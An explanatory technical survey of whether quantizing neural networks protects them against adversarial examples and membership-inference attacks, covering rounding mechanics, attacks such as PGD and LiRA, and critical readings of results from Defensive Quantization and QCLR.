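# Quantization as a defence against adversarial examples and membership inference: mechanisms and evidence

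## What quantization changes in a network, and the two attacks it is said to blunt

Quantization makes a neural network smaller and faster by storing its numbers with fewer bits. A network processes its input by multiplying and adding with millions of stored numbers. During training, each of these usually takes up 32 bits, enough for billions of distinct values. Quantization replaces each number with one from a much shorter list of allowed values (256 at 8 bits, 16 at 4 bits, 4 at 2 bits). *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021) reports that going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory for these numbers to a quarter and the computation for matrix multiplication to a sixteenth.

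Some researchers have claimed that quantization has two side benefits for security. One claim is that a quantized network is harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has changed very slightly so that the network misclassifies them. The other is that a quantized network reveals less about its training data, making membership inference harder. In that attack, the attacker tries to tell whether the training data included a particular person's record. If either claim held at the bit-widths people deploy, the protection would require nothing extra, since developers quantize their networks anyway.

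### Rounding to a grid

The most common scheme, uniform quantization, spaces the allowed values evenly; *OneComp* (2026), a paper on compressing generative models, still describes it that way. The scheme has three parameters. The bit-width b sets how many allowed values there are, namely 2^b. The scale s is the distance between neighbouring values, also known as the quantization step. The zero-point z is the integer that stands for the real number 0, so that zero survives quantization exactly. A real number x turns into an integer q as follows:

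q = clamp(round(x / s) + z, 0, 2^b − 1)

The clamp moves any result below 0 up to 0 and any result above 2^b − 1 down to that limit. The device stores q. The value that q represents in the computation is

x̂ = s · (q − z)

Suppose a quantizer covers the range from −0.5 to 1.0. With b bits it can represent 2^b evenly spaced values, which have 2^b − 1 steps between them. The step size is therefore 1.5/255, or about 0.0059, at 8 bits, 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.5 at 2 bits. The zero-points, which are the integers that represent 0, are 85, 5 and 1 respectively. To store 0.37 at 4 bits, the quantizer divides it by 0.1 to get 3.7, rounds that to 4 and adds the zero-point to get 9. Converting back gives 0.1 × (9 − 5) = 0.4.

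| Original number | 8 bits: stored integer and value | 4 bits: stored integer and value | 2 bits: stored integer and value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 148, 0.3706 | 9, 0.4 | 2, 0.5 |
| −0.12 | 65, −0.1176 | 4, −0.1 | 1, 0 |
| 1.30 | 255, 1.0 | 15, 1.0 | 3, 1.0 |

Inside the range, rounding shifts a number by at most half a step, which is 0.003 at 8 bits, 0.05 at 4 bits and 0.25 at 2 bits. The number 1.30 is outside the range, so it is clipped to 1.0 at any bit width. A wider range would fix this clipping error, but it would also make the steps larger and increase the rounding error for all the other numbers.

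How the engineer settles this trade-off can matter as much as the bit-width. Nagel and colleagues quantized the activations of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, to 4 bits. Its accuracy on the ImageNet validation images fell from 69.68% in full precision to 18.82% when the range ran from the smallest to the largest value, but only to 59.07% when the ranges were chosen to minimize quantization error. Both are "4-bit" versions of the same network, and a result about one need not hold for the other.

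### Weights, activations and biases

A network layer computes Wx + b from its input x and then applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights W and biases b are fixed once training ends. The activations, the values passed from one layer to the next, depend on the network's input.

Rounding the weights happens once and produces a slightly different network, which applies the same altered rule to every input. The engineer can read the range of values directly from the weights. Rounding the activations happens each time the network runs, and the engineer has to estimate their range from sample data. If the aim is to stop a small change to the input from having an effect, only activation rounding acts on that change directly, while weight rounding can help only by producing a network that resists such changes better.

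Quantization usually changes biases very little. *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference* (Jacob, Kligys and colleagues, 2017) describes the Google scheme that TensorFlow Lite adopted, with 8-bit weights, 8-bit activations and 32-bit biases. The hardware multiplies 8-bit integers and adds up the products in a 32-bit accumulator. The bias is added to that sum, so it uses the accumulator's scale, which is the weight scale times the activation scale, and a zero-point of 0. With a weight step of 0.01 and an activation step of 0.05, the bias step would be 0.0005. Jacob and colleagues explain that biases need the extra precision because each bias entry is added to many outputs, so an error in it shifts all of them in the same direction and does not average out. Biases are also a tiny fraction of the parameters, so storing them at lower precision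 would save little space.

Engineers write W4A8 for 4-bit weights with 8-bit activations. Security studies differ in what they quantize. *Bits for Privacy* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) quantizes only the weights and leaves the activations in full precision, whereas *Revisiting Privacy Risks in Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Fu, Li and Wang, 2026) quantizes both to the same bit-width.

### Quantizing after training, or during it

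Post-training quantization (PTQ) converts a trained network to lower precision. It needs no labels or further training, only a small calibration set to determine the activation ranges, which Nagel and colleagues estimate is usually 500 to 1,000 images. Converting to 8 bits loses little accuracy; their ResNet50 went from 76.07% to 75.87% on ImageNet. At 4 bits, the rounding method matters much more. Rounding each weight of ResNet18 to its nearest 4-bit value left an accuracy of 23.99%, while AdaRound, which rounds each weight up or down depending on which disturbs the layer's output less, kept 68.60%. The privacy experiments use AdaRound repeatedly.

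Quantization-aware training (QAT) includes rounding in the training process so that the network can adapt to it. Training adjusts each weight using a gradient, which measures how the loss, or the network's error, would respond to a tiny change in that weight. But rounding is a step function whose slope is zero on each step and undefined at the edges, so the gradient carries no information through it.

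The usual solution is the straight-through estimator. In the forward pass, the network rounds as it would in deployment. In the backward pass, the training program treats rounding as the identity function inside the quantizer's range, with a slope of 1, and uses a slope of 0 outside it. Training also keeps a full-precision copy of the weights. An update of 0.01 would be lost on a grid with a step of 0.5, but in the full-precision copy such updates add up until the rounded weight changes. With QAT, Nagel and colleagues kept ResNet18 above 68% accuracy with both weights and activations at 4 bits. Rounding also obstructs attackers who need gradients, but they can use the same estimator.

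Binary networks are the most extreme case, with weights that take only the values −1 and +1. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, trained some on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes. A full-precision ResNet-18 reached 94.46% accuracy, one with binary weights 93.18%, and one with binary weights and activations 87.67%. A ternary network adds the value 0. Three values carry log2(3), or about 1.58, bits of information, which explains the name "1.58-bit". The name comes from BitNet b1.58, a language model that Ma and colleagues described in 2024.

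BitNet learns its ternary weights during training. Zhang and colleagues reached the same precision with PTQ, using the integers 0 to 2 in the formula above. On CIFAR-100, the best of their three methods reached 67.61% accuracy, compared with 70.22% at full precision. One-bit PTQ reached about 1%, which is chance level for 100 classes.

The most widely adopted quantization settings are 4 and 8 bits, according to Fu and colleagues. Results for binary and ternary networks help show how a mechanism works because the rounding is so coarse, but an effect that appears only below 4 bits would not protect most deployed networks.

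### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is another valid input, within a distance ε of x, that the classifier puts in a different class (Croce and Hein, 2020, *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*). Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right when an attacker searches for such inputs.

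A value of ε means little unless the distance measure is also given. Under the L-infinity bound, ε limits the largest change to any single input value. A common choice for colour images is 8/255, which lets each colour value, on its scale from 0 to 255, move by up to 8. Under the L2 bound, ε limits the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares), and the attacker can spread the change out or concentrate it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). On a scale from 0 to 1, an L2 bound of 0.5 lets an attacker shift every value by about 2.3/255, or a single value by half its range. A quantizer may well respond differently to these two changes.

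The quickest attack takes a single step. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The success of so crude a step was part of the paper's argument that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. In a linear function, many small changes to the inputs add up. If 3,072 inputs have weights of average size 0.01, moving each input by 8/255 (about 0.031) in the worst direction shifts the output by almost 1. In the paper's experiments, one type of network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered by the step, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

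FGSM aims at speed. It was never meant to find the best attack, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out, and taking several smaller steps does better. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. It usually starts from a random point near x, takes a step of size α along the sign of the gradient, and, if the result has left the allowed region, moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Then it computes a new gradient and repeats:

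x(t+1) = Project(x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓ loss at x(t)))

Gupta and Ajanthan attacked their full-precision ResNet-18 with 20 steps of size 2/255 within an L-infinity bound of 8/255, which reduced its accuracy from 94.46% to 0.00%.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave reasons to treat PGD as a serious test. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers with much higher loss. From this they conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. They also trained networks on the adversarial examples that PGD found, a procedure called adversarial training, and a CIFAR-10 network trained this way kept 46% accuracy under the attack. But the conjecture only concerns what an attacker can find with gradients,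 so it gives little assurance when a network's gradients are useless, as rounding can make them.

A threat model also specifies what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has the network's architecture and parameters, and so can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. They may search by trial and error, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network and hope that these also fool the target, which is called a transfer attack. Black-box attacks should do less damage, and they did against the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which kept 64% accuracy under transfer attacks. When a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, the likely explanation is gradient masking, where the gradients are uninformative even though adversarial examples exist.

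An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the defence. If the defence produces useless gradients, for instance, the attacker substitutes better ones. Croce and Hein observed in 2020 that more powerful or adapted attacks had broken most of the defences published in the preceding years, and that researchers kept reporting robustness their defences did not have, often because they had tuned PGD badly.

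Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero in computer arithmetic when the network is very confident. To address this, the other uses a loss that stays the same when all the network's raw outputs are multiplied by a constant. The third attack, FAB, is a white-box attack of a different design. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and gets 5,000 queries per run. Croce and Hein ran the set on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases they measured lower accuracy than originally reported, and for 13 models the figure dropped by more than 10 percentage points.

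AutoAttack was proposed only as a minimal test, and its four attacks were not designed for quantized networks. A quantized network that fails the test is not robust at the tested bound, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to an attacker who knows how the rounding works.

The robustness claim is that a quantized network keeps more accuracy than its full-precision original at the same ε, against an attack that works equally well on both. Galloway, Taylor and Moussa made an early version of this claim in 2018 for networks with quantized weights, and Gupta and Ajanthan dispute it. It is hard to ensure that the attack works equally well on both networks. If PGD stalls on the flat steps of the quantization function, the quantized network's higher accuracy reflects the attack's failure and is little evidence that the network is more robust.

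### Membership inference

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, posed the basic privacy question of whether someone with a record and access to a trained model can tell if the record was in the model's training data. Membership can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on patients with a certain disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis. Shokri and colleagues used Google's and Amazon's commercial services to train models on retail purchases, and their attack reached a median accuracy of 94% on Google's and 74% on Amazon's, where guessing gives 50%.

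Membership inference is possible because training lowers the loss on the training examples in particular, so models tend to do better on examples they have seen. The simplest attack computes the model's loss on a record and declares the record a member of the training set if the loss is below some threshold.

Shokri and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish members of the target model's training set from non-members. The attacker does not know which records are members, so the attacker first trains several shadow models to imitate the target, using similar data of the attacker's own choosing. Because the attacker knows which records are in each shadow model's training set, the attacker can run both members and non-members through the shadow models, label the outputs "in" or "out", and train the classifier on them. The attacker then applies the classifier to the target model's output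 on the record in question.

Threshold attacks, and to a degree this one, still misclassify some images that are easy for the model. A model will be confident about a plain photograph of a ship whether or not it trained on that photograph, so an attack with a single threshold for all records tends to label the photograph a member either way. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading (2024)* notes that setting the threshold separately for each sample makes the attack much stronger.

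The likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) of Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, takes this to its conclusion. For one target record, it goes like this:

1. Train many shadow models, half of them with the record in their training data and half without it. Carlini and colleagues used 256 for most datasets.
2. Read off each shadow model's confidence p in the record's true class, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). Raw confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, while the converted values roughly follow a bell curve.
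3. Fit one bell curve to the values from the "in" models and another to those from the "out" models. This takes only two means and two variances.
4. Query the target model on the record and convert its confidence in the same way.
5. Divide the height of the "in" curve at that value by the height of the "out" curve. A large ratio is evidence of membership.

Suppose the target model gives a record a confidence of 0.995, which converts to about 5.3 on the logit scale. If the "in" values average 6 and the "out" values average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, the observed value is about 11 times as likely if the record is a member. For an image that is easy to classify, the averages might instead be 6 and 5.8. The same confidence then gives a ratio of about 0.9, which is no evidence of membership. A threshold on the loss cannot distinguish these two cases, because the loss is the same in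 both.

Training new models for every query takes a lot of computation, so LiRA also has an offline version that uses only "out" models trained in advance. It tests whether the target's confidence is surprisingly high for a non-member. According to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions (2026)*, researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best black-box attack when false positives must be extremely rare.

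Most older evaluations ignored that last condition. They reported average accuracy over equal numbers of members and non-members, which can hide an attack that identifies a few members reliably. Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. A blunt attack flags 600 of the members and 400 of the non-members, so it is right 60% of the time. A selective attack flags only 51 records with high confidence, of which 50 are members, and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is about 51%, barely better than chance.

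At a false positive rate of 0.1%, or one false positive per 1,000 non-members, the selective attack still identifies 50 members, a true positive rate of 5%. The blunt attack provides no way to separate its true positives from its false ones. If its positives are discarded at random until one non-member is left, only one or two members remain.

The gap matters in practice when members are rare. Among 100,000 records with 1,000 members, the blunt attack would flag 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so about 1.5% of the people it flagged would be members. The selective attack would flag 50 members and 99 non-members, so about a third of the people it flagged would be members, and those 50 would suffer a real breach of privacy.

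Carlini and colleagues found the same pattern in real attacks. On a CIFAR-10 model, the simple loss threshold had an accuracy of about 60%, but at a false positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. Of the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, which the attack ranked as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The attack was good only at recognizing non-members. An older attack by Long and colleagues had an accuracy of just 53.5%, but identified 2.2% of members at the same false positive rate. LiRA identified 8.4% on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100.

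Quantization might shrink the small average difference between members and non-members, making a threshold attack less accurate, yet leave the few records that the network has memorized most strongly as exposed as before. The claim that it protects privacy therefore needs testing at low false positive rates. The network's accuracy should be reported too, since a network that guesses at random also leaks nothing. Zhang and colleagues ran LiRA on networks after PTQ and reported up to a tenfold reduction in leakage at the lowest precision, with some loss of accuracy. Fu and colleagues tried eight attacks on six quantization methods and concluded that networks at 4 to 8 bits remain largely as vulnerable as their full-precision originals.

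## Rounding perturbations away in the activations

The simplest argument for quantization as a defence is that rounding discards small differences. If a number lies exactly on an allowed value and changes by less than half a quantization step, it rounds back to that value. A coarse quantizer might therefore remove an attacker's small changes before they affect the classification.

### Rounding the input image

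Researchers first tried rounding the image before it enters the network. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) cut the colour depth of images from 8 bits to as few as 1. Rounding turns many slightly different images into the same one, which leaves an attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. They used this mainly to detect attacks. Their system classified each image both as received and after "squeezing" it by rounding or smoothing, and rejected the image if the predictions were too far apart. It caught 98% of adversarial examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with about 5% false positives. But the attackers in these tests did not know about the defence, and Xu and colleagues said robustness to adaptive attackers needed further investigation.

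How much of a perturbation rounding removes depends on how close the colour values are to the rounding thresholds. At 3 bits, the allowed values are about 36 apart (255/7). If an attacker can change each value by at most 8, rounding removes any change to a value midway between two thresholds. But the attacker can push a value within 8 of a threshold across it, and rounding then turns a change of 8 or less into a change of about 36. If an image's colour values were spread evenly over the range, about 44% of them would be that close to a threshold.

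Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *QuSecNets*, built the rounding into the network as its first layer, with thresholds that are fixed or learned during training. Fixed thresholds raised accuracy on MNIST from 1.48% to 97.51% under a white-box FGSM attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. MNIST suits the defence unusually well because nearly all its pixels are close to black or white. With two levels and a threshold at 0.5, a black pixel that the attack raises to 0.3 still rounds to 0.

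Khalid and colleagues found no comparable gain against FGSM on CIFAR-10, whose images have colours throughout the range. Their defence also did little against an attack that makes large changes to only a few pixels. Xu and colleagues had found the same weakness, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Under another attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy was higher in the white-box setting (54%) than in the black-box setting (50%), which is a sign of gradient masking.

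Adaptive attacks soon got past input rounding. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) ran an optimizer that looked for small changes and checked after each step whether the rounded image still fooled the classifier. They succeeded on every image they attacked, on MNIST at 1 bit and on CIFAR-10 at 3 bits, but rounding forced them to make larger changes. On MNIST, the average L2 size of the changes rose from 1.38 without rounding to 3.86 at 1 bit, but it was only 1.69 at 2 bits and 1.43 at 3 bits. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.214 to 0.945 at 3 bits, which He and colleagues still considered imperceptible. Their search was not guaranteed to find the smallest changes, so a better attack might need smaller ones.

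Thermometer encoding goes further than rounding. It replaces each colour value with a row of digits that record whether the value exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and so on, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Buckman and colleagues, who proposed it in 2018, reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity bound of about 8/255, or 80% with adversarial training.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the encoding by computing gradients as if each of its steps were a smooth ramp. Accuracy fell to 0% for the encoding alone and to 30% for the encoding combined with adversarial training, which is lower than adversarial training achieves on its own. They also defeated colour-depth reduction on ImageNet, using the straight-through estimator.

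### What rounding does to a change in an activation

An attacker cannot set the network's activations directly. A change to the image passes through at least one layer before it reaches a quantizer, and by then it may be larger or smaller than half a quantization step.

Suppose 3-bit activations cover the range from 0 to 6. The eight allowed values are then 6/7, or about 0.857, apart. An activation of 1.00 rounds to 0.857. If an attack raises it by 0.20, to 1.20, it still rounds to 0.857 and the change vanishes. If the attack raises it by 0.30, to 1.30, it passes the rounding threshold at 1.286 and rounds to 1.714, so rounding enlarges the change from 0.30 to 0.857.

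A short calculation, which is not taken from any of the papers discussed here, shows how these two cases balance out. Call the step s and the change d, with d smaller than s, and suppose the activation is equally likely to lie anywhere between two thresholds. The change then crosses a threshold with probability d/s. If it crosses, the rounded value moves by a full step, and otherwise it stays put. This gives:

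expected absolute change = (d/s) · s = d

expected squared change = (d/s) · s² = d · s

Without rounding, the two figures would be d and d². Rounding therefore leaves the expected absolute error as it was and multiplies the expected squared error by s/d, which is always more than 1. With the 3-bit step of 0.857, the numbers look like this:

| Change before rounding | Chance of crossing a threshold | Squared change without rounding | Expected squared change with rounding |
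|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 6% | 0.0025 | 0.043 |
| 0.20 | 23% | 0.04 | 0.171 |
| 0.80 | 93% | 0.64 | 0.686 |

Rounding distorts the smallest changes most in relative terms, but squared error exaggerates how much this helps the attacker. The next layer adds up many activations, each multiplied by a weight, and the attack pushes all of them in whichever direction raises the loss. Suppose it moves 1,000 activations by 0.1 each and their weights all have size 0.01. Without rounding, the sum shifts by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1. With rounding, about 117 activations move by a full step and the rest don't change. The sum still shifts by about 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. So rounding adds a little noise, but on average it neither weakens nor strengthens the attack.

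All this assumes that the activations lie at random relative to the thresholds and that the attacker ignores where the thresholds are. An attacker who could choose the direction of each change could push each activation toward its nearer threshold. For changes of up to half a step, this would double the chance of crossing a threshold to 2d/s.

Rounding works better as a defence when the activations cluster near the allowed values. Many networks have a cluster at 0 because their activation function replaces every negative number with 0. In the 3-bit example, rounding removes any change below 0.429 to an activation of exactly 0, but it enlarges a change between 0.429 and 0.857 to 0.857. Any gain from rounding therefore depends on where the activations lie relative to the thresholds, which must be measured.

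### Error amplification

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, made such measurements and found that rounding the activations left networks easier to fool. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with uniform activation quantization and ReLU6, an activation function that sets negative values to 0 and caps the rest at 6. They then attacked these with FGSM at 8/255, using the straight-through estimator so that rounding would not block the gradients. (Gradient masking, they found, explained the apparent robustness of the tanh-based activation quantizer in *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2018).)

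One of their classifiers, a 28-layer Wide ResNet, kept 39.3% accuracy under attack at full precision, 30.2% with 5-bit activations and 14.1% with 3-bit activations. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed between full precision and 5 bits (94.8% and 94.7%), so testing only on clean images would have missed the difference. VGG-16, an older design without skip connections, lost 25.3 points under attack at 5 bits.

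To find the cause, Lin and colleagues compared a layer's activations A on a clean image with its activations A′ on the adversarial version, using a normalized distance:

D = ‖A − A′‖₂ / ‖A‖₂

A D of 0.1 means that the change is a tenth as large as the activations. D was measured after the first convolutional layer of the Wide ResNet, on 128 test images attacked at bounds from 1/255 to 8/255. Rounding to 3 bits reduced D when the perturbation was small, but increased it once the perturbation exceeded about 3/255.

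Activations at or near 0 would produce this crossover, because rounding removes changes of less than half a step from them and enlarges changes just above half a step. Randomly placed activations would not, since by the calculation above, rounding would increase their squared error at every perturbation size, and proportionally most at the smallest. Many of the first layer's activations were therefore probably at or near 0, and rounding did absorb small perturbations there. At the usual bound of 8/255, however, the perturbation was already well past the crossover.

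Perturbations also grow as they pass through a network. In VGG-16, D increased from one layer to the next, and did so faster with fewer bits. Lin and colleagues call this error amplification. A perturbation small enough for the first quantizer to remove may be too large for a later one to remove, and the later one then enlarges it.

*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) analyses a related process, the build-up of rounding errors without an attack. Each layer adds its own error. If the errors are independent and later layers pass them on at the same relative size, their squares add up, so in a plain network the total error grows with the square root of the depth. In a residual network, where each layer adds its output to a running total, the error stays bounded if those outputs are scaled down by the square root of the depth.

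This could help explain why VGG-16 lost more accuracy than the deeper Wide ResNet, although the two networks also differ in other ways. Amplification may also vary across layers. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) found that errors from rounding the weights were amplified most in the last few layers, especially the final one.

*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) applies the amplification argument to quantized language models on phones and other small devices, claiming that the adversarial perturbation and the rounding error reinforce each other at every layer. This would require the rounding errors to point in the same direction as the attack, but they have no tendency to do so when activations are randomly placed.

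The accuracy figures are also unreliable because they come from a single-step attack, FGSM. When Lin and colleagues attacked the full-precision Wide ResNet with PGD at the same bound, its accuracy fell to 1%. Nearly all the images still classified correctly under FGSM therefore had adversarial examples that FGSM had missed. The fall from 39.3% to 30.2% shows that FGSM missed fewer of them on the 5-bit network. Under a strong attack, both networks' accuracy would probably be near zero.

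Later measurements also do not show accuracy under attack falling steadily with each bit removed. Tao and Wong (2022), in *ODG-Q*, trained a smaller network, ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 at several bit-widths, quantizing both weights and activations. Under 20 steps of PGD, the network kept 21.2% accuracy at 32 bits, 18.7% at 8 bits and 9.1% at 4 bits. Accuracy then rose to 17.8% at 3 bits and 24.4% at 2 bits, the last of which is higher than at full precision.

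*On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) reports that Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner also found that robustness does not consistently rise or fall as bits are added. It also cites work by Gorsline, Smith and Merkel suggesting that quantization has little or no effect on accuracy at a critical attack strength. That would fit a crossover like the one in the Wide ResNet, with quantization absorbing perturbations on one side and enlarging them on the other.

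### Defensive Quantization

If perturbations stayed small all the way through the network, every quantizer would work in the range where rounding removes them. This is the aim of Defensive Quantization, the training method that Lin and colleagues proposed. It limits the network's Lipschitz constant, which is the smallest number k such that the distance between two outputs is never more than k times the distance between the corresponding inputs. For a chain of layers, the constants multiply into an upper bound:

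Lip(network) ≤ Lip(layer 1) × Lip(layer 2) × … × Lip(layer L)

Sixteen layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, could enlarge a perturbation by a factor of about 18. If every layer's constant is at most 1, the perturbation cannot grow.

For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the Lipschitz constant under the L2 distance is the largest singular value of W, meaning the most that W can stretch any vector. Computing singular values throughout training would take too long. Lin and colleagues instead push each weight matrix towards orthogonality, because an orthogonal matrix has singular values of exactly 1. The network minimizes

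loss = cross-entropy + (β/2) · Σ ‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix, the sum runs over all weight matrices, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

In practice, this does not guarantee that perturbations stay small, because the penalty only encourages orthogonality. Lin and colleagues also flatten the four-dimensional weights of convolutional layers into a matrix, but a convolution applies those weights to overlapping patches of the image. A 3×3 convolution can therefore stretch its input by up to three times as much as the flattened matrix would. *Gradient ℓ1 Regularization for Quantization Robustness* (2020) makes a similar objection, that regularizing weights is well defined only for two-dimensional matrices, such as those in fully connected layers.

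The bound also ignores rounding. Two activations on either side of a threshold can be arbitrarily close together and still round to values a full step apart, so a quantizer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Keeping the perturbation small makes activations less likely to cross a threshold but does not rule it out.

Defensive Quantization still performed much better against FGSM than ordinary quantization. The table gives the Wide ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with β = 0.001 for Defensive Quantization.

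| Activation bits | Ordinary training: clean | Ordinary training: FGSM | With penalty: clean | With penalty: FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% | 95.9% | 49.1% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% | 95.8% | 51.8% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% | 95.8% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% | 95.6% | 51.3% |
| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% | 95.6% | 50.4% |
| 1 | 42.0% | 9.0% | 95.8% | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement over the original full-precision network comes from the penalty, which raised accuracy under attack from 39.3% to 49.1% without quantization. Quantization added at most another 2.7 points, at 5 bits, and only 0.7 points at 4 bits. With a weaker penalty (β = 0.0006), the 1-bit and 2-bit networks beat full precision by 2.6 and 2.2 points, but the 3-bit, 4-bit and 5-bit networks fell below it. With 10,000 test images, each accuracy has a sampling error of about half a point. The table is good evidence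 that the penalty stops quantization from making FGSM more effective, but much weaker evidence that quantization protects the network.

Little of the gain remained under stronger attacks. Lin and colleagues ran these tests with 1-bit activations and β = 0.002. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Defensive Quantization raised accuracy over the normally trained network from 39% to 53% under FGSM, but only from 1% to 4% under PGD. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, accuracy under PGD rose from 5% to 10%. By their formula, PGD took only 10 steps of 1/255 at this bound, so even these figures may be too high. Adding the method to PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped somewhat more, raising accuracy from 44% to 50%.

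In some of Lin and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 tests, their method reduced robustness to black-box attacks, although they also state that it consistently improves it. Against PGD examples transferred from a separately trained VGG-16, the method without adversarial training lowered accuracy from 64% to 50% at 8/255 and from 42% to 27% at 16/255. On SVHN, it raised accuracy slightly, from 58% to 60% at 8/255. The black-box attacks still did far less damage than the white-box ones, so these results show no sign of gradient masking.

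Tao and Wong later retested Defensive Quantization as a baseline for their own defence. On their 4-bit ResNet-20, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under 20-step PGD from 9.1% to 24.3%, and under black-box PGD from 22.8% to 29.7%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 87.5% to 84.7%, whereas Lin and colleagues had seen it rise.

The white-box gain looks large mainly because ordinary 4-bit quantization did so badly. The undefended full-precision network kept 21.2% accuracy under the same attack, only 3 points less than the defended 4-bit one. That attack was probably weak, since Gupta and Ajanthan's 20-step PGD left an undefended network with 0.00%. Tao and Wong did not run AutoAttack, and the benefit of Defensive Quantization might shrink further under it.

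### QCLR

The idea that rounding absorbs perturbations reappeared in October 2026 in work on recognizing human actions. In *QCLR*, Chen, He and colleagues (2026) added quantizers to three networks that identify actions, such as sitting down or waving, from the moving 3D coordinates of a person's joints. They say the quantizers protect the networks by absorbing small perturbations and by breaking the flow of gradients.

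QCLR first rounds every input coordinate to the nearest 0.1. It then applies vector quantization to the network's features, replacing a whole list of numbers with the closest entry in a learned codebook. The codebook for spatial features has 512 entries, and the one for temporal features has 256. QCLR also rounds attention weights, which control how the network combines the features, to the nearest 0.001.

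Chen and colleagues tested it against three white-box attacks and one black-box attack. PGD ran for 300 steps with a perturbation budget of 0.01. SMART, an attack designed for skeleton data, also ran for 300 steps. APGD-DLR, one of AutoAttack's two self-adjusting versions of PGD, ran for 100 steps with half of PGD's perturbation budget. All three white-box attacks used the straight-through estimator to get gradients past the quantizers. The black-box attack, BASAR, always succeeds eventually, so robustness is measured by how far it has to move the joints.

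The results below are for SkeletonCLR, one of the three networks, on NTU-60, a dataset of 60 action types. The percentages are the attacks' success rates on samples the network had classified correctly.

| Quantization | PGD, budget 0.01 | SMART | APGD-DLR, budget 0.005 | BASAR, average joint movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.98% | 100% | 99.42% | 0.09 |
| Input only | 84.46% | 100% | 59.93% | 0.35 |
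| Features only | 5.94% | 3.28% | 100% | 0.06 |
| Both (QCLR) | 5.99% | 4.13% | 54.86% | 0.36 |

With only the features quantized, PGD succeeded on about 6% of samples with a budget of 0.01, while APGD-DLR succeeded on all of them with a budget of 0.005. If both budgets use the same distance measure, every sample had an adversarial example within PGD's budget, and PGD failed to find one for about 94% of samples. BASAR needed smaller perturbations than on the undefended network. On this network, quantizing the features disrupted the search of two attacks but absorbed little or none of the perturbations.

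By the same reasoning, at least 54.86% of samples have adversarial examples against the full defence at a budget of 0.01, although PGD found them for only 5.99%. The true share is probably higher, because PGD reached 84.46% when the feature quantizers did not interfere with it.

The evidence for absorption is stronger for the input rounding. It cut the success rate of APGD-DLR by about 40 points, and it forced BASAR, which uses no gradients, to move the joints almost four times as far. With both levels of rounding in place, coarsening the input step lowered APGD-DLR's success rate from 89.09% at a step of 0.01 to 67.62% at 0.05 and 54.86% at 0.1. Chen and colleagues take the results against APGD-DLR and BASAR as confirmation that QCLR does more than obscure gradients.

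Yet they themselves say input rounding works because it hinders attacks that rely on subtle variations to adjust their step size or probe the decision boundary. An attack can fail for that reason even when adversarial examples are close by.

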